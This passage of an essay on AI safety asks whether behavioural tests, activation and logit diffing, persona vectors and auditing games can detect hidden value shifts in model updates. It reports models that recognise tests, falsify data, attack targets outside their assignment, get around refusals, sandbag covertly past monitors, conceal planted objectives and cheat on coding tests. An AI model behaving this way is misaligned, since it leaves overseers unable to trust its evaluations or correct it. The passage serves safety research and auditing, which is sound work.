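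OpenAI checked whether test awareness explained GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour in a simulation of internal coding work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if awareness always prevented misbehaviour, that difference would have reduced Astra's flags by only about 7%, but Astra received 53% fewer flags for severe actions than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer. The awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement. They might also have recognised tests without saying so, which is harder to rule out for Astra because it tends to write shorter reasoning.

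Apollo found much more awareness in its own tests. It tested a nearly finished Astra for three days. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. In one task, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But given the awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

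If Astra had recognised half of the 10,000 runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, its misbehaviour rate in the other half would have been 0.34%, still about a hundred times lower than Sol's. But this calculation assumes that Astra wrote down every suspicion and was no more suspicious when strongly tempted to misbehave. Apollo could not confirm either assumption in three days.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises and found that it attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could get hurt, the result is much weaker evidence of how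 it would behave in the real world. The Institute could not yet tell whether this was the reason, and noted that other models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

### What OpenAI concedes about GPT-6 Astra

On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". One of Astra's good results came from a honeypot in a set of extremely hard security problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI notes that the test covered two planted services in one unusual kind of task, so it provides limited evidence about anything else.

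To avoid testing only what it had trained, OpenAI wrote several of the alignment tests after Astra's training was over. In one of them, the model received a warning or was refused access during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the obstacle in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Since this test played no part in Astra's training, the improvement suggests that Astra learned something more general than the training examples, though the behaviour did not disappear.

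OpenAI makes a more worrying concession about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. According to OpenAI's card, as quoted by the AI news site Transformer, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it" if Astra tried to sandbag covertly. The experiments tested whether Astra could sandbag when told to, so they are not evidence that it does so unprompted. But Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like. This is one employee's suspicion, though his job puts him in a good position to notice such behaviour.

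Sandbagging could undermine the review of updates, because most rules that require a new evaluation depend on how capable a model is. If an update made a model more likely to hide its abilities, the model would look less capable, and the developer might review it less thoroughly than necessary.

### How far the experiments apply to ordinary updates

Researchers built many of these models only to demonstrate the effect. They chose poisonous recipes and insecure code because they expected training on them to do damage, and no developer would knowingly use such data in a product. In terms of the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the experiments show that a shifted model can be almost certain to pass narrow tests, but they don't show whether 10% of ordinary updates carry a latent shift or one in 10,000.

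Anthropic's study is the closest to real practice because it used production tasks and a fault that ordinary training produces, but the researchers helped the model discover how to cheat. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is some evidence that a narrow training signal can have broad effects in a real product, though that shift did not stay hidden for long.

Another objection is that several of the shifts were easy to see once someone asked the right question. A maritime setting exposed the shift in the recipe model, and agentic tasks exposed the one in Anthropic's. The researchers had the advantage of knowing what was in the training data, but a developer has that data too, and if drift is confined to retraining, the developer knows which data to look at. For each update, it could write tests that imitate the prompts in that update's training set, including their format and standing instructions,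 without knowing which examples were harmful. Such tests would probably have exposed most of the conditional shifts in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, and they would have helped with subliminal learning too if they covered the right trait. They would work less well for a large update with millions of varied examples, where a harmful cue might appear in only a handful.

Defenders can also point out that realistic tests make models less suspicious. Astra mentioned a test in under 10% of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks but in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but OpenAI also found that Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring roughly as often in the simulation as in real use. Replaying real work may largely solve the problem of models recognising tests of everyday conduct.

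Behavioural testing is much harder for rare and serious situations. A developer can replay a million ordinary conversations, but its records may not contain a single case in which a model had a real chance to blackmail an employee or disable its own monitoring. The developer then has to invent such situations, and these are the tests a capable model has most reason to suspect. If the model behaves well, the developer may not be able to tell from its outputs alone whether it would have done the same had it believed the opportunity was real.

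## Whether examining a model's internals closes the gap

A developer has the weights of both the old and new versions of a model, and the data used to retrain it, so it can look for the change inside the network as well as in the outputs. This is probably the best reply to the problem of latent shifts, because if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, something in its weights must cause that.

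### Comparing activations

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows exactly what training changed, but the result is billions of small numbers that nobody can interpret. Researchers therefore mostly compare activations. These are the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes a text, and unlike the weights, they change with every word.

Model diffing is the study of how two models differ, usually in their activations. The developer runs the same text through both versions, records the activations at the same layer and the same word, and subtracts one set from the other. This is fairly easy for an update because it starts from the old weights, so a given number tends to play the same role in both versions. It is much harder for a replacement with a different design. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares an update to a new edition of an encyclopedia,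 where an editor needs to check only the new entries. It compares a model with a different design to an edition in another language.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed one of the simplest methods:

1. Take 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the update, and run the first five tokens of each through both versions.
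2. At the middle layer, subtract the old activations from the new ones. For the token in position j, the difference is δⱼ = hⱼ(new) − hⱼ(old), where h stands for the list of activations.
3. Average each δⱼ over all the passages. Anything peculiar to one passage mostly cancels out, which leaves whatever the training added everywhere.
4. Translate the average into words. The researchers insert it into the model at the end of a prompt made of repeated words, so that the model tends to name the word that the inserted numbers resemble.
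5. Add a magnified copy of the average to the model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts. This exaggerates whatever the training added.
6. Show the results to another language model, which guesses what the training was about and can question both versions to check its guess.

One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from training data in which a reader would have seen only lists of numbers. Step 4 produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 5, when the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

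Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 models whose training they knew. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six had learned to keep a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. When given the results of steps 4 and 5 and allowed five questions, the guessing model identified at least the broad subject of the training for 30 of the 33 models, or 91%. Without those results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. It was less good at details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the internal evidence.

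A behavioural test can expose a conditional shift only if it includes the right cue. These results matter for latent shifts because the researchers found the trace in web passages unrelated to the training.

### Why ordinary updates may leave fainter traces

Minder and colleagues warn against expecting the same success with ordinary training. They suspect that the traces are so clear because every training example shared a theme, so the network could reduce its errors by always favouring that theme. When they compared three models before and after ordinary chat training, they found no clear trace, except possibly a handful of Chinese phrases such as "under the condition", which may have had nothing to do with the training. Three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret food, medical or satellite images showed faint traces that sometimes revealed the subject.

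Diluting the training data had a similar effect. Minder and colleagues took 40,000 documents that taught a false fact and mixed in unrelated text. Adding just 4,000 unrelated documents weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the guessing model's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. Some of this was because the models had learned the false facts less well. But when the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the data that cause emergent misalignment, the traces weakened while the misalignment largely persisted. (They remained clear enough for the guessing model to beat its rival with 50 questions.)

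Mixing ordinary examples into the training data can therefore weaken the evidence of a harmful shift more than it weakens the shift itself. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with 20% insecure code, standard questions almost entirely failed to detect the shift. That experiment used four ordinary examples for every insecure one, more dilution than Minder and colleagues tried, so comparing activations might not have detected the shift either.

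The order of training matters too. Minder and colleagues compared some of their altered models with versions from before any chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the false facts. The guessing model still did about as well. A developer who adds a small batch of bad data at the end of an update therefore has a good chance of seeing its effect, but a much smaller chance if the same batch is mixed into a large and varied dataset.

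More sensitive methods may recover some of what dilution hides. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ(new, x) − ℓᵛ(old, x),

where ℓ is the score. They suggest about 1,000 passages of 30 tokens each, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position they note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and then count which tokens turn up most often.

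Comparing a model's scores before and after training can detect changes far too small to appear in a reply. Suppose training raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to ten in a million in texts unrelated to baking. The model would still almost never write the word, but the word's score would be about 2.3 higher (the natural logarithm of 10), and the same small rise at thousands of positions would stand out. Kocher and colleagues' method beat Minder and colleagues' at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data. It needs the model's full scores but not its activations, so a developer could let outside testers use it without handing over the weights.

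### Measuring a trait that someone has named

Model diffing looks for any change. A developer who already has a particular trait in mind, such as flattery, can instead measure that trait directly with a persona vector, a technique that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The developer gives the model some instructions that bring the trait out and others that suppress it, and records the activations in each case. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector is the difference between the two averages:

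v = average h (trait brought out) − average h (trait suppressed).

The developer can then measure how far the activations behind any reply point in the direction of v. *CS 224R Final Report* (2025), a student project at Stanford, explains that this gives a single number for each reply. If the hospital's chatbot averaged 2.0 on the flattery vector in July and 3.5 in August, on the same questions, the developer would have reason to investigate even if the replies still looked acceptable. (The numbers are invented.)

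Persona vectors can also help before an update. Chen and colleagues used them to predict from the training data which traits would shift. The developer runs the example replies through the current model and checks whether they point further towards flattery than the model's own replies would. If they do, training on them will probably make the model more flattering, and the developer can remove the worst examples before training. This is an advantage of confining drift to retraining, because a developer can screen a dataset only if it has one before the model changes.

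The approach suits supervised fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies during training. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for instance, OpenAI could have screened the conversations it had collected, but it could have measured the replies encouraged by the new reward only as training went on. A more basic limit is that someone has to describe the trait first. A set of vectors for flattery, deception and cruelty might show no change in a model that had become more reckless.

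### When a difference in activations is a difference in values

Activations can change a great deal without any change in values. In Bakman and colleagues' construction, one table of weights, W₁, becomes AW₁, and the next, W₂, becomes W₂A⁻¹. This multiplies every list of activations between the two tables by A, which can make the numbers look completely different, but the outputs stay the same for every possible input. Two models that would always behave identically have the same values. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce changes that cancel so exactly, but the size of a difference in activations is still a poor measure of its importance.

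To make differences easier to interpret, researchers often train a separate network, called a dictionary, that breaks activations down into features. Each feature is a pattern that responds to something recognisable, such as legal language or requests for medical advice. Training one dictionary for both models can show which features only one of them has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier versions of this technique struggled with narrow updates. The paper's improved version found the features responsible for the new behaviour in ten models with deliberately introduced changes, but it performed only as well as simpler methods that use no dictionary.

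A new feature can come from the data rather than from a change in the model. If the developer studies the old model on general text and the new one on its training conversations, some features will appear only because the conversations differ from general text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a remedy that changes the data and the model in separate steps, so that researchers can tell which one produced a feature.

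Even a correctly identified feature may have little effect on a model's answers. The researchers behind Anthropic's tool test a feature by suppressing or amplifying it while the model answers. Suppressing a feature they call "Chinese Communist Party alignment" in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which is good evidence that the feature normally helps to prevent such discussion. Amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. This second feature may therefore contribute little to what the model ordinarily writes, and a developer who reported it as a change in values would probably be wrong.

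Anthropic also notes that a single comparison can surface thousands of features, only a few of which may matter. If there are 3,000 and each takes a reviewer five minutes, the review takes 250 hours of work. A large company with a few weeks between updates could manage that, but one that updates every five hours could not. An AI system could do the reviewing, but the check would be less independent if that system came from the same lineage as the model being checked.

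The tool also can't show whether a feature is deliberate or accidental, so the developer still needs a record of the changes it intended.

### Auditors who don't know the answer

Interpreting a difference is much easier for someone who knows what training did. Auditing games test whether people can manage without that knowledge. In the best-known one, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, the systems that score replies during training, and to act on them. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained the model to conceal this and gave four teams different levels of access to it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective.

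This shows that skilled people can sometimes find an objective that a model conceals, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effects of skill and luck. The teams also knew they were playing a game, which gave them more reason to keep looking than a developer has when examining its fortieth update after finding nothing in the first 39. In another game, auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

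Kocher and colleagues tried their own method on a public copy of Marks and colleagues' model. A single pass over the scores turned up words related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. That is impressive for a method not aimed at those subjects, but the pass may have missed up to two-thirds of the claims. The results also depended on the choice of text. The researchers found words for colours, which pointed to a claim about replies in Spanish, only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. The method therefore reduces the sampling problem but does not eliminate it.

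The researchers also had the list of claims when they matched words to it. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and might suspect an obsession with desserts. That would be a useful lead, since an auditor who asked for a few dozen recipes would probably notice the chocolate. The auditor would find it harder to get from "math", another of the words, to the actual claim, which was that reward models score replies higher when they reassure users that mathematics can be difficult.

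Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

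With an ordinary chat window, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the altered model continued as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Tools that examined internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but slightly reduced the auditor's success on the models with the stronger training against confession.

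The auditor had trouble partly because it couldn't use what it found. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. One tool for examining the models' internals correctly pointed to features about programming problems and their input and output, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might well have made the connection, and better models were available by late 2026.

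AuditBench is a somewhat unfair test of the reply about retraining, because the auditor had only the altered model and no tools that compared it with the original. A developer checking an update has both models. Comparing the two made a very large difference in Minder and colleagues' experiments, though those models were also unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly concede that the narrow, deliberate training of their models may leave clearer traces than faults that emerge on their own.

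### The shifts that a method misses

Planted faults are useful because researchers know how many there are and can count the misses, which nobody can do for an ordinary update. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by having language models look for patterns in their replies to 1,000 WildChat prompts. They found changes that Google had not documented, such as a rise in the share of replies with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. But they point out that their framework can assess only the differences it finds, not the ones it overlooks.

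Kempf and colleagues did discover one miss, because they knew what to look for. They tested the same methods on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The methods detected that its replies had become shorter and worse, but missed the assumption, which the model never expressed in its replies to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think someone with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it. This is a good argument for internal methods, although they didn't test it.

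How much a clean result should reassure a developer depends heavily on the share of shifts that the method catches. Suppose again that 10% of updates carry a harmful shift, and that shifted models pass the behavioural tests as often as sound ones, so that a pass leaves the probability at 10%. Suppose also that an internal check raises a false alarm for 5% of sound updates. If it catches 91% of shifts, the probability that an update with a clean result is shifted is

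(0.10 × 0.09) / (0.10 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.0%.

If the check catches a third of shifts, the probability is 7.2%. If it catches 5%, it flags shifted and sound models equally often, and the probability stays at 10%. The published experiments support the first two figures for planted changes. But Minder and colleagues found no clear traces of chat training, which is a reason to fear that the result for diffuse changes is closer to the third figure.

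Examining the internals of production models doesn't let a company work out what share of their faults it has found, either. It does offer more than behavioural testing alone, and the company can try to fix any fault it finds this way. Anthropic has experimented with features and other ways of reading a model's internals in the alignment assessment of a new model, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and the effect of later training on "transgressive actions".

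A developer could get a better estimate by planting faults under realistic conditions. It could make a second version of the real update with a small amount of harmful data scattered through the training set, then give both versions to auditors without telling them which is which. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, but the harmful data would be diluted by ordinary training data, which is what makes real updates hard to interpret.

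Anthropic suggests that its tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before the release. This is plausible because the flattery affected replies on many subjects, so it might have left traces almost everywhere. But the researchers had not yet applied the tool to frontier models. OpenAI could test the suggestion if it still has the weights from before and after the update.

### A baseline that nobody has verified

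Comparing internals weakens the inheritance argument, which assumed that developers test an update only in the ways they tested the original. Model diffing gives the developer a kind of evidence about the update that it didn't have when it released the original. It can look directly for changes, including ones that the behavioural tests miss.

But comparing internals, like comparing outputs, can't reveal a fault that both versions share. In Anthropic's analogy, an encyclopedia editor can skip the old entries because people trust the previous edition. If a language model has passed only behavioural tests, there isn't the same basis for trusting it in situations those tests didn't cover.

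The developer could compare the original with an earlier checkpoint, such as the model before chat training, but that checkpoint's values are unverified too. Going back further eventually leads to the random weights that training started from, and explaining how the original differs from those means explaining the whole model.

The baseline therefore limits how confident anyone can be in the update. If the developer is 90% confident that the original's values are what it intended, and 99% confident that the update changed nothing important, it should be about 89% confident in the update (0.90 × 0.99, ignoring the chance that the update repaired a fault). A perfect comparison would raise this only to 90%. These figures support the limited claim that retraining adds little risk, since the update lowers confidence by only about one percentage point. But becoming more than 90% confident that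 the model's values are right takes evidence about a single model, with no trusted predecessor to compare it to. AuditBench tested tools for examining a model's internals on that task, and they helped only with the models that were easiest to audit.
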